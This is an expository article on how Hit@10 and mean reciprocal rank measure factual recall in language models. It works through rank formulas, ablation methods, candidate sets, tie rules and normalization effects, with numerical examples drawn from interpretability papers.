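# Hit@10 and mean reciprocal rank as measures of factual recall in language models, and how they respond to ablation

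## What the two scores measure and what ablation does

Hit@10 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) are scores for systems that answer a question with a ranked list. Hit@10 is the share of questions whose correct answer is among the first ten entries. MRR is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. Both scores are easy to apply to a language model because it assigns a number to every entry in its vocabulary whenever it predicts a word, which produces a ranked list. To test factual recall, researchers give the model the start of a factual sentence and check the rank of the correct ending.

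Researchers who study the inner workings of these models also use the scores to measure the effects of ablation, which means switching off part of a model. They score the model on a set of facts, ablate some part of it, and score it again. A large drop suggests that the part had something to do with those facts, though researchers disagree about whether it stored them or only helped retrieve them.

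### From a prompt to a ranked list

The fact that the official language of France is French can be written as a fact triple, with a subject (France), a relation (official language) and an object (French). *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this fact through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model small enough to analyze part by part. The model receives the prompt "The official language of France is" and has to complete it.

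A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). The target token is the one that counts as the right answer. If the object is several tokens long, researchers usually score only the first. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running sum that every later part of the model takes its input from and adds its output to.

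GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain a set of attention heads and one MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers call it a feed-forward layer). Attention heads carry information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each token so far and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a fixed output vector and a coefficient that depends on what is in the stream at that moment. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning parts that an experimenter can switch off separately. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write a whole layer as one addition:

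h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + F(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, A(l) is the summed output of that layer's heads, and F(l) is the output of its MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v), with the sum running over all tokens v

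Yu and Ananiadou give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The order stays the same, as it always does under softmax, so it makes no difference whether one sorts by logit or by probability. The target's rank is its place in the sorted list:

rank = 1 + the number of candidates with a higher logit than the target

The candidates may be the whole vocabulary or a shorter list that the experimenter has chosen.

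The same calculation can be done at any layer. Yao and colleagues applied the matrix to the stream partway through the model and plotted the rank and probability of "French" layer by layer. The rank improved gradually through the early and middle layers and reached 1 after the MLP layer numbered 17. After that, only the probability could still increase. Two of the heads that feed this MLP layer have fairly clear roles. One produces tokens related to the relation, such as "language". The other brings information from the position of "France" to the end of the prompt, and its output already contains "French" when converted into token scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that this head extracts the answer from the subject's position rather than just passing along the country's name for the MLP layer to convert.

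### The two formulas

Each fact yields one rank. For n queries:

Hit@k = (1/n) Σ 1[rank ≤ k]

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rank

The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hit@10, also called HIT@10, Hits@10 or top-10 accuracy, is the case k = 10. Suppose the targets of five queries have ranks 1, 1, 4, 9 and 30.

| Rank of target | In the top ten? | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
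| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.033 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** | **0.479** |

Hit@10 counts the target at rank 9 the same as the targets at rank 1. MRR depends mostly on the two targets at rank 1, which contribute 2 of the 2.394 in summed reciprocal ranks, or about 84%. The mean rank is 9, mostly because one target is at rank 30. The harmonic mean of the ranks is about 2.1, and MRR is its reciprocal.

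One score does not determine the other. If Hit@10 is 0.80, MRR can be barely above 0.08 (every hit at rank 10, every miss near the bottom of a long list) or as high as 0.82 (every hit at rank 1, every miss at rank 11).

The divisor in the Hit@10 formula is the number of queries. Yao and colleagues describe it as the vocabulary size, which must be a mistake, because dividing by tens of thousands of tokens would make every score close to zero, and their results run up to 1.00.

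### Where the scores come from

MRR came to question answering through TREC, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for search technology. The eighth round, in 1999, added a question answering track. In *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*, Voorhees describes it as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering without a restricted domain. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, each system received 200 short factual questions and returned up to five ranked answer strings for each. A question scored zero if none of its answer strings was correct. Under that rule, the five queries above would give an MRR of 0.45 instead of 0.479, because ranks 9 and 30 would earn nothing. A language model ranks its entire vocabulary, so every target earns some credit unless the experimenter adds a cut-off.

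Hits@10 comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of fact triples. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues tested whether a model could restore a missing entry in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). They removed the subject from a known triple, tried every entity in the database in its place, sorted the resulting triples by the model's score and recorded the rank of the true one. They did the same with the object, then reported the mean rank and Hits@10, the proportion of correct entities ranked in the top ten.

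Their results show why a mean rank alone would not have been enough. On data from WordNet, a dictionary database with about 41,000 entities, an earlier method called Structured Embeddings put 68.5% of the correct entities in the top ten, while a baseline that ignores the relation put only 35.3% there. But Structured Embeddings had a mean rank of 1,011, much worse than the baseline's 315, because the correct answers to the remaining third of its queries ranked thousands of places down. How far an answer falls below the top ten has no effect on Hits@10 and barely affects MRR.

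In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) extended this kind of scoring from databases to language models with LAMA, a test built from fact triples and question-answer pairs. They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranked the true word against the other words in a fixed vocabulary. LAMA has its own rules for that vocabulary and for questions with several right answers. Its score is precision at k, or P@k, which is 1 for a fact if the true word is among the top k and 0 otherwise. Averaged over facts, P@10 is Hit@10. This differs from document search, where precision at 10 is the share of the ten results that are relevant.

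Petroni and colleagues cite the knowledge-graph work as the basis for their metric, but they applied it to a different kind of model. Bordes and colleagues had trained their model on triples so that it could rank triples, whereas the language models in LAMA had learned to predict words in running text. Petroni and colleagues explicitly assume that a model that ranks the true words high has more factual knowledge. Later work that treats a change in rank as a change in knowledge relies on the same assumption.

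### Switching a component off

To ablate a component is to overwrite its output with some other value and run the model again, with everything else left as it was. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common variants in one notation. Let A(x) be the component's output on prompt x. The variants differ in what takes its place:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
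- Mean ablation puts in the average of A over many prompts of the same kind.
- Resample ablation puts in A(x′), the component's output on another prompt x′ drawn at random.

In each case the new value carries no information about the current prompt. Other methods keep some of that information by adding random noise to the output or by taking the replacement from a prompt that closely matches the original.

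Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "French" on the France prompt and adds 1 to it on average over prompts about many countries. Zero ablation removes all 3, while mean ablation removes 2 and leaves the average in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the general case, in which a head's output is its mean plus a deviation that depends on the input, so zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling is less predictable. If the replacement comes from a prompt about Brazil, "French" may lose its 3 while "Portuguese" gains 3, and both changes hurt the rank of "French". These figures cover only the head's direct contribution to the logits. The later layers also receive the altered stream, so their outputs change too.

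The Brazil case illustrates Li and Janson's distinction between deletion, where the model loses the information that the component supplied, and spoofing, where the replacement value introduces false or incoherent information. Both can lower a score, and the choice of ablation can change the size of the drop considerably.

To measure the effect of ablation, researchers subtract the ablated model's score from the intact model's score. Yu and Ananiadou collected 1,350 sentences for which GPT2-large had the correct token in its top ten, with answers such as languages, capitals and colours. For each sentence, they picked the ten MLP neurons, out of more than 180,000, that they estimated most raised the log probability of the correct token, and set them to zero. MRR fell from 0.361 to 0.201, and the average probability of the correct token fell from 7.1% to 3.4%. In Llama-7B, a larger model, the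 same procedure lowered MRR from 0.551 to 0.312.

Yu and Ananiadou's choice of sentences guaranteed that Hit@10 was 1.00 before ablation. MRR was only 0.361, so most of the targets were in the top ten but not first. Ablation could therefore lower Hit@10 on these sentences or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

In one of their comparisons, ablation raised MRR. When they removed the ten neurons with the largest coefficients, whether or not these favoured the right answer, MRR in GPT2-large rose from 0.361 to 0.439. They suggest that such neurons may support competing tokens. Removing ten neurons chosen for the length of their output vectors barely changed MRR (0.363). The drop to 0.201 therefore depends on which ten neurons are removed.

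Larger ablations need a comparison of this sort even more, since a model with many components missing will do worse at almost anything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built one into their measure. Alongside the chosen set of components they ablated a random set of the same size and the same mixture of types, and then computed:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the chosen set ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

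They used accuracy, which is Hit@1 when the candidates are the whole vocabulary, but the formula works equally well with Hit@10 or MRR. The random set corrects for the size of the ablated set and for little else. Li and Subramani found that ablating the heads and MLP layers chosen for one task hurt performance on a different task about as much as ablating those chosen for that different task.

Ablation can also remove everything except the part being studied. Yao and colleagues kept a circuit, which is a small network of components and connections, and set the rest of the model's connections to zero. They then used Hit@10 to measure how much of the original performance the circuit could reproduce alone.

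### Recall from the weights and retrieval from the prompt

"Retrieval" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean bringing a fact encoded in the weights to the output, as with "French" in the example above. It can also mean finding a piece of text in the prompt and copying it, which is the usual meaning in papers about "retrieval heads". "Retrieval from context" is the clearer name for copying.

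If the sentence "Most people in France speak French" comes before the prompt, a model can rank "French" first by copying it. A fall in MRR after an ablation might then be due to damaged copying, and we would learn nothing from it about what the weights contain. The model can't copy the answer from the original prompt, because "French" does not occur in it. Attention heads still carry information across the prompt, as the head that draws on the position of "France" does, but the answer has to come from the weights.

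Ablation can damage a model's ability to find an answer in the prompt without lowering its average score on knowledge benchmarks. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the model must produce the letter of the right option. This requires some knowledge and the ability to find the matching letter in the prompt. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers, with a single attention head left in each of the last two, and it still scored 66%. Zeroing either of those two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the average on six benchmarks of factual and commonsense knowledge stayed at 39%.

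That 39% is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing alone would score roughly a third on the six benchmarks, which mix two-way and four-way choices, and the cut-down model had little knowledge left to lose. A second experiment by Bick and colleagues, on Zamba2-7B, a model that combines attention with a recurrent design, avoids this problem. When they disabled the ability of nine attention heads to gather information at the end of the prompt, the model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on the knowledge benchmarks stayed at 70%, far above chance.

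Several of these benchmarks test common sense more than fact triples. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) comes closer to the France example, with questions such as which country Paris belongs to. Ablating the heads its method identifies severely damaged retrieval from context, but accuracy on tasks that rely on knowledge stored in the weights, including these questions, stayed near its original level.

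The separation also appears when researchers identify the important heads for each kind of task independently. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked the heads of several small models twice, once on tasks that draw on the prompt and once on tasks that draw on the weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top 2% of heads in the two rankings did not overlap. The top 10% shared 15.7% of their heads, somewhat more than the 10% expected by chance, so a few heads probably serve both kinds of task. The top 20% shared 18.6%, close to the roughly 20% expected by chance.

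Prompts that contradict what a model has learned make it harder still to separate copying from recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of such conflicts in which "context heads" and "memory heads" exchanged roles after a slight change in the degree of contradiction. A head that merely copies on one set of prompts may therefore contribute to recall on another, so an experimenter who wants to set the copying heads aside has to identify them on prompts like those in the test.

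## Choices that change the score before anything is ablated

Scores before and after an ablation depend on choices unrelated to the model's components. The experimenter decides which tokens the target competes against, how to treat a second correct answer, how much of a long answer to score and how to word the prompt. The cut-off also makes a large difference. On LAMA's Wikidata facts, Petroni and colleagues found that BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences, ranked the right word first about 32% of the time and in the top ten about 60%.

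### The candidate set

The models in LAMA had vocabularies ranging from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo. A larger vocabulary has more tokens that could outrank the right one, so Petroni and colleagues made every model rank only the 21,000 or so tokens that all the vocabularies shared. Others use the model's full vocabulary, as *KoRe* (Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano, 2026) does to test a method of feeding knowledge-graph facts to a language model. One can also rank the target only against answers of the right type, such as languages.

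Shortening the list of candidate tokens can never worsen the target's rank, because removing other tokens cannot move the target down. Suppose that after "The official language of France is" a model's four highest-ranked tokens are, in order, "the", "a", "not" and "French". In the full vocabulary, "French" has rank 4 and adds 0.25 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, but on a list of languages it has rank 1 and adds 1.

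The length of the list also determines what a random ranking would score. If the target is equally likely to land on each of N places, it lands in the top ten with probability 10/N (for N of at least 10). Each place r has probability 1/N and earns 1/r, so the expected reciprocal rank is:

chance MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) / N

| Candidates (N) | Chance Hit@10 | Chance MRR | An MRR of 0.40, adjusted for chance |
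|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 (GPT-2's vocabulary) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.400 |
| 21,000 (LAMA) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.151 |

With ten candidates, Hit@10 is always 1, so it doesn't measure recall. An MRR of 0.40 is far above chance when the model ranks the full vocabulary, but not much better than guessing when it ranks a list of ten.

The last column uses a correction from research on knowledge graphs, where the number of candidates varies a great deal between databases. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, began with the mean rank. A mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates and about what chance gives among 20. Their adjusted mean rank index takes this into account:

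AMRI = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (expected mean rank − 1)

If N candidates are ranked at random, the expected mean rank is (N + 1)/2. The adjusted mean rank index is 1 when every target ranks first and 0 when the mean rank equals this expected value. A mean rank of 10 gives an index of about 0.05 with 20 candidates and 0.99998 with a million.

Berrendorf and colleagues also showed that scores can mislead when the candidate set changes. They used a model that matches entities in a Chinese knowledge graph with their English counterparts. The usual test takes its candidates only from the test pairs, so a smaller test set means fewer candidates. When they scored one trained model on test sets of different sizes, its Hits@1 and mean rank both improved as the test set shrank, while the adjusted index barely changed. In two earlier papers, researchers had trained on a growing share of the data, tested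 on the rest, and attributed the better scores to the extra training data. The adjusted index confirmed that extra training data helped this model, but the raw scores could not have established this because the test set shrank as the training set grew.

Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, extended the correction to Hits@k and MRR:

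adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

They tried it with four models on four databases that ranged from 14 to about 40,000 entities. By raw MRR, a model called TuckER did better on the smallest database than on the largest. After adjustment, the order reversed. With 14 candidates, chance alone gives an MRR of 0.23. (For chance MRR their appendix uses the approximation ln N/(N − 1), which gives 0.256 for ten candidates where the exact value is 0.293.)

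Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, which is the distance from chance in standard deviations. For Hit@10 over n queries with N candidates each, chance is p = 10/N and the standard deviation under random ranking is √(p(1 − p)/n). The variance formulas in their appendix omit the division by n, but the z-score depends heavily on it. A Hit@10 of 0.13 among 100 candidates is one standard deviation above chance with 100 queries and more than three with 1,000.

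These corrections are less useful for language models than for knowledge graphs. On a full vocabulary, the adjustment is too small to notice, and a uniformly random ranking is a very weak baseline because a model that can guess the type of answer will already rank "French" well above most of the vocabulary.

The choice of wrong answers matters as well as their number. In *Common Sense Beyond English*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked models to pick the one true everyday statement out of five, so chance was 20%. They made the false statements by blanking out one to three words of a true one and filling each gap with a token ranked between 200th and 300th for that position, to keep the false statements implausible. The best model, XLM-R Large, picked the true English statement 90% of the time. A test over the whole vocabulary also includes the tokens ranked 1 to 199, which are the ones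 that push a target out of the top ten.

### Several correct answers, and ties

Belgium has three official languages. Suppose a model's ranking for the Belgium prompt begins "French", "Dutch", "the", "not", "German", and the test set contains one fact for each language. Raw ranking keeps every token in the list. Filtered ranking, which Bordes and colleagues introduced for knowledge graphs and which is also used in LAMA, removes the other known correct answers before ranking the target.

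| Target | Raw rank | Filtered rank |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch | 2 | 1 |
| German | 5 | 3 |
| **MRR** | **0.57** | **0.78** |

A more generous rule treats Belgium as a single question and scores it by the best rank of any correct answer, which gives an MRR of 1. Cavicchini and colleagues accept any correct answer on one of their three datasets. Questions with more correct answers are easier under this rule.

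Filtering removes other correct answers from the ranking only if the database lists them. One of LAMA's sample prompts calls for the name of a country that Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with. The expected answer was Uganda, but BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models tested, ranked India first and Uganda second. Kenya has relations with both, so the filtered rank of "Uganda" is 1 if the database also lists India and 2 if it does not. Lin and colleagues object that many words correctly complete an everyday statement such as "birds have ___", and that LAMA's ranking tends to ignore this.

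Spelling and grammar cause a related problem. When predicting the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and the target, "Labor", fifth. When predicting what kind of animal an English bulldog is, it ranked "dogs" first and the target, "dog", third. Filtering by database entry doesn't catch either case, because the database has only one form of each answer. Both predictions get full credit under Hit@10 but only partial credit under MRR, so part of the gap between the two scores may come from spelling and grammar.

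Ties need a rule too. When Berrendorf and colleagues read through published code for knowledge-graph models, they found four, and the papers themselves seldom specified which one they had used:

- The optimistic rank puts the target ahead of everything it ties with.
- The pessimistic rank puts it behind.
- The realistic rank is the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks.
- The non-deterministic rank is whatever place the sorting routine happens to give.

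Cavicchini and colleagues compute a token's rank as 1 plus the number of tokens with higher logits. This rank is optimistic because it gives every tied token the best of the tied places. A broken model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same logit would have an optimistic rank of 1 on every query, and therefore a perfect Hit@10 and MRR. Its realistic rank, which averages the tied places, would be 25,129. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank for this reason. It can be fractional. If two tokens tie for places 10 and 11, both get a rank of 10.5 and miss the top ten.

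Exact ties should be rare when a model computes its logits in 32-bit precision. They are more likely in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, which represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so two tokens whose logits differ by less than that can end up tied.

### First token or whole answer

If a test scores only the first token of a longer answer such as "New Delhi", a model gets full credit for "New" even if it would have continued with "York". Filtering out another correct answer by its first token can also remove the target, if both answers begin with the same token, such as "South".

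Petroni and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only facts whose object is a single token. They argued that generating longer answers involves many settings, such as how to compensate for length, that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They had to drop two of the five relations in one of their sources because most of the objects were too long. Which facts qualify also depends on the model's vocabulary, since a name that is one token for one model may be three for another. Lin and colleagues point out that the restriction is unworkable in languages such as Chinese, where even an ordinary word like "library" takes several tokens.

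Cavicchini and colleagues rank each token of the answer in turn and keep the worst rank. An answer whose tokens rank 3, 1 and 12 gets a rank of 12, which is a miss for Hit@10, although its first token alone would be a hit. Scores under this rule can't be higher than first-token scores on the same facts.

Another way is to score whole strings. Lin and colleagues hide each word of a sentence in turn and add up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. An experimenter can then rank the sentences by their totals. This suits a short list of candidates, but an open question has no list, so the experimenter has to have the model write one.

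*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole answers using beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. It collects 50 answers per question and orders them by probability, calculated as the product of each answer's token probabilities. Its hit ratio is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 50, and its MRR uses the rank of the first correct answer. Both measures differ from scores over a vocabulary. The hit ratio is closer to a Hit@50 than to a Hit@10. Long answers tend to rank lower because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, and beam search may discard an answer with an unlikely first token before generating the rest of it.

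On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B had a hit ratio of 31.6%, an MRR of 0.152 and an accuracy of 13.1%. On a second set, drawn from Wikidata, the figures were 67.0%, 0.315 and 20.7%. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between hit ratio and accuracy as a sign that the model learned many of these facts in training but gives wrong answers a higher probability. That may be true of some facts, but more than two thirds of the PopQA questions had no correct answer in the list of 50, and a correct string far down such a list is weak evidence of knowledge. In their example, which asks what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, "Yungay Province", came 29th with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. A model could produce that string by repeating the name in the question and adding a common word.

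Their results also include a case where the two rank scores moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of right answers relative to selected wrong ones. On the Wikidata questions, the hit ratio fell from 67.0% to 47.5%, while MRR rose from 0.315 to 0.375. Fewer questions had a correct answer in the list, but when one did, it tended to rank higher.

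Liu and colleagues also report the average probability of the correct answer, which rose from 12.4% to 33.9% on PopQA after the same training. The hit ratio after training was only 18.1%, so the average must leave out the questions without a hit. The averages before and after training therefore cover different sets of questions, and part of the rise may come from the harder questions dropping out.

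### Prompt wording and answer format

LAMA uses one hand-written sentence pattern per relation. Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings sometimes gave better or worse results, and they describe their scores as a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge. They also tested the effect of wording by taking ten Wikipedia sentences for each of up to 100 facts per relation, hiding the object in each sentence and comparing its rank across sentences. The ranks were fairly stable for BERT and one version of ELMo, and varied more for two other models. The stable models had probably seen more of the test sentences in training, so memorization may partly explain their stability.

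A prompt can also let the model start with something other than the answer. Cavicchini and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on SimpleQuestions, a set of questions that a single fact can answer. They compared the model alone, the model with relevant facts written in the prompt, and the model with their own method, which supplies the facts as compressed vectors. In the version below, they had also trained the system on questions from the same dataset.

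| | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.8% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 23.3% |
| With facts as text | 6.2% | 46.7% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| With KoRe, trained on questions | 51.5% | 67.1% | 72.1% | 77.8% |

The text version has the best Hit@10 of the three, but its Hit@1 is far below KoRe's. Cavicchini and colleagues do not report MRR, but the hit rates at their four cut-offs put it between 0.25 and 0.36 for the text version and between 0.58 and 0.64 for KoRe. Readers given only MRR would therefore rank these two in the opposite order from readers given only Hit@10.

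Cavicchini and colleagues suggest that the text version may begin with a conversational preamble, which would rank an opening word first and the answer just behind it. They leave testing this to later work, but it fits the table, where three fifths of the targets rank between 2 and 5. Counting which tokens rank first would be a simple check. If they are mostly words like "The", the low Hit@1 comes from the style of the response, but if they are mostly wrong answers, it comes from factual errors. The text version has the facts in its prompt, so its scores measure retrieval from context, but a preamble would lower scores for recall from the weights in the same way.

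### What a paper has to state

The score also depends on how results are averaged. Petroni and colleagues average within each relation first and then across relations, so a relation with 765 facts counts as much as one with 2,937. On their three relations about births and deaths, this gives BERT-large a P@1 of 10.5%, while averaging over all the facts directly would give 11.0%. The gap grows when relations differ more in size and difficulty.

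A reader who wants to compare one paper's Hit@10 or MRR with another's therefore needs to know:

- the candidate set and its size, and any cut-off below which MRR counts as zero
- the treatment of other correct answers and of spelling variants
- the rule for ties, and the numerical precision of the logits
- whether the rank belongs to the first token, the worst token or the whole answer
- the exact prompt, including any instructions or examples before the question
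- the selection of facts, in particular whether the study kept only those already in the model's top ten
- whether the average runs over facts or over relations

A reader can correct for some of these differences afterwards. The chance adjustment depends only on the number of candidates, so readers can apply it to published scores without access to the model, according to the documentation of PyKEEN, a software library for knowledge-graph models. PyKEEN allows the adjustment only for realistic ranks, so the reader needs to know the tie rule first. If a paper releases the logits for each query, readers can also apply their own candidate set, filter and tie rule, but changing the prompt requires running the model again.

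## How a small internal change moves each score

If the candidate set, prompt and tie rule are fixed, an ablation can change the scores only by changing the logits. Many logit changes affect neither score, and some affect one much more than the other.

### From a removed vector to a new rank

Let h be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, and let u_t be the output vector of token t, meaning that token's row in the matrix that produces the logits. Leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply first, the token's logit is the dot product of the two:

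z_t = u_t · h

If an ablation removes a vector v from h, the logit becomes u_t · (h − v), a change of −u_t · v. If v was adding 3 to the logit for "French" and 1 to the logit for "Dutch", removing it lowers them by 3 and 1. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the change in the logit is linear in v, but the resulting change in probability is not.

The rank depends on differences between logits. Define the target's lead over a competitor c as

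lead(c) = z_t − z_c = (u_t − u_c) · h

The target's rank is 1 plus the number of competitors over which its lead is negative. Removing v changes each lead by −(u_t − u_c) · v. Ties aside, the rank can change only if at least one lead changes sign. If every lead changes by less than its own size, Hit@10 and MRR do not change.

Suppose the correct answer, "French", has a logit of 15, "Dutch" has 13, and no other token comes close. Ablating one head lowers "French" by 1.5 and "Dutch" by 0.2. The lead shrinks from 2 to 0.7, so "French" is still first and neither score changes. Also ablating a second head with the same effect puts "French" 0.6 behind "Dutch", and the reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5. An experimenter who ablated the heads one at a time would see no change in either score, although each ablation reduced the lead by 1.3. The effects of separate ablations on a rank score therefore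 need not add up to the effect of the joint ablation, even when their effects on the logits do.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect the tokens' probabilities or ranks. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a four-token vocabulary whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 gives the same probabilities, because each number is 3 higher than before. A fall in the target's logit therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how its competitors' logits changed.

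In another of their examples, run in reverse, logits of 2, 3, 4 and 7 give the last token a probability of 0.93. Removing a vector that contributes 1, 1, 1 and 3 to these logits leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lowers the probability to 0.64. All four tokens keep their ranks, so no rank-based score changes, whichever token is the target.

### What the linear formula leaves out

The rescaling step is called normalization. GPT-2 uses a version called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. The subtraction and the multiplication are linear, so researchers can absorb them into the output vectors. The division is harder because removing v also changes σ. Researchers often keep σ at its original value so that the linear formula still applies.

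In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the linear estimate of its effect on the correct token's logit with the actual effect of subtracting the head's output before the final normalization. Across 1,000 stretches of text, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. When they trained a version of the model with a fixed number in place of σ, the discrepancy fell to zero.

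An error of that size matters less for ranks than for logits. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes σ 2% smaller. The linear formula gives a new logit of 14.5, but dividing by the smaller σ raises it to about 14.8, so more than half of the expected fall disappears. The smaller σ also enlarges every other logit by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. GPT-2 is a slight exception. Its LayerNorm ends by adding constants, which contribute a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of σ, so tokens with nearly equal logits can swap places. The Llama models use a simpler normalization without those constants, so for a vector removed from the final stream, the linear formula gives the correct order even when the logits are wrong.

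Some neurons affect the logits mainly through σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which sit in the last layer and have large output vectors that barely affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the output matrix is almost insensitive to those dimensions. Their output still enlarges the stream's vector, which increases σ and shrinks all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues fixed six of these neurons at their mean values, first letting σ respond and then holding it constant. Holding σ constant made the effect on the model's loss much smaller, but it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Ablating an entropy neuron can change the model's confidence in "French" considerably while leaving the ranking,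 and so both scores, nearly unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that affect the order of tokens but aren't specific to any fact. These "token frequency neurons" raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If such a neuron was suppressing common words, ablating it would raise "the" relative to "French" on every prompt. Hit@10 over the full vocabulary could then fall for facts about languages, capitals and colours. The fall should be smaller on a candidate list of languages, since their names differ less in frequency from one another than from "the".

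The formula also assumes that v is the whole change in the final stream. This holds for a component in the last MLP layer, but removing an earlier component can also change what later layers output. Some of those layers may compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair, while others may lose an input they depended on. Yu and Ananiadou identify early "query neurons" that contribute mainly by activating later neurons that promote the answer. For these neurons, u_t · v may be close to zero, yet they report that intervening on 1,000 of them can substantially change the prediction. Predicting the new rank therefore requires the total change in h, which usually means running the ablated model.

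### What a fall in rank costs

When a lead changes sign, the loss in score depends on where in the list it happens. The table gives the loss for a single query, which must be divided by n in a test with n queries.

| Target moves from | Loss in reciprocal rank | Loss in Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 50 to 500 | 0.018 | 0 |

A fall of one place from rank r lowers the reciprocal rank by 1/r − 1/(r + 1), or 1/(r(r + 1)). One fall from rank 1 to 2 therefore lowers MRR as much as 55 falls from rank 10 to 11. Hit@10 doesn't change when an answer falls from 1 to 2, but it loses a hit with each fall from 10 to 11.

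When the correct answer drops from first to tenth, Hit@10 doesn't change, but reciprocal rank falls by 0.9. Reciprocal rank changes much less further down the list, where a drop from rank 11 to the bottom of the vocabulary lowers it by at most 0.091. Neither score is much use for studying facts whose correct answers the model ranks in the hundreds.

The size of a rank change is also a poor guide to the size of the logit change behind it. Suppose an ablation lowers the logits of two targets by 2 relative to all other tokens. The first target led the runner-up by 3, so it stays at rank 1. The second was at rank 50 with 450 tokens less than 2 logits below it, so it drops to rank 500. Reciprocal rank stays the same for the first target and falls by 0.018 for the second.

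### When the scores disagree

Suppose an ablation changes the five ranks from the first worked example as follows.

| Rank before | Rank after | Change in reciprocal rank | Change in Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.667 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | −0.011 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | +0.078 | +1 |
| **Mean** | | **−0.230** | **+0.20** |

After the ablation, Hit@10 rises from 0.80 to 1.00, while MRR falls from 0.479 to 0.249. Four of the five targets move down, including both that had ranked first. An author could describe the ablated component as an obstacle to recall by reporting only Hit@10, or as essential to it by reporting only MRR.

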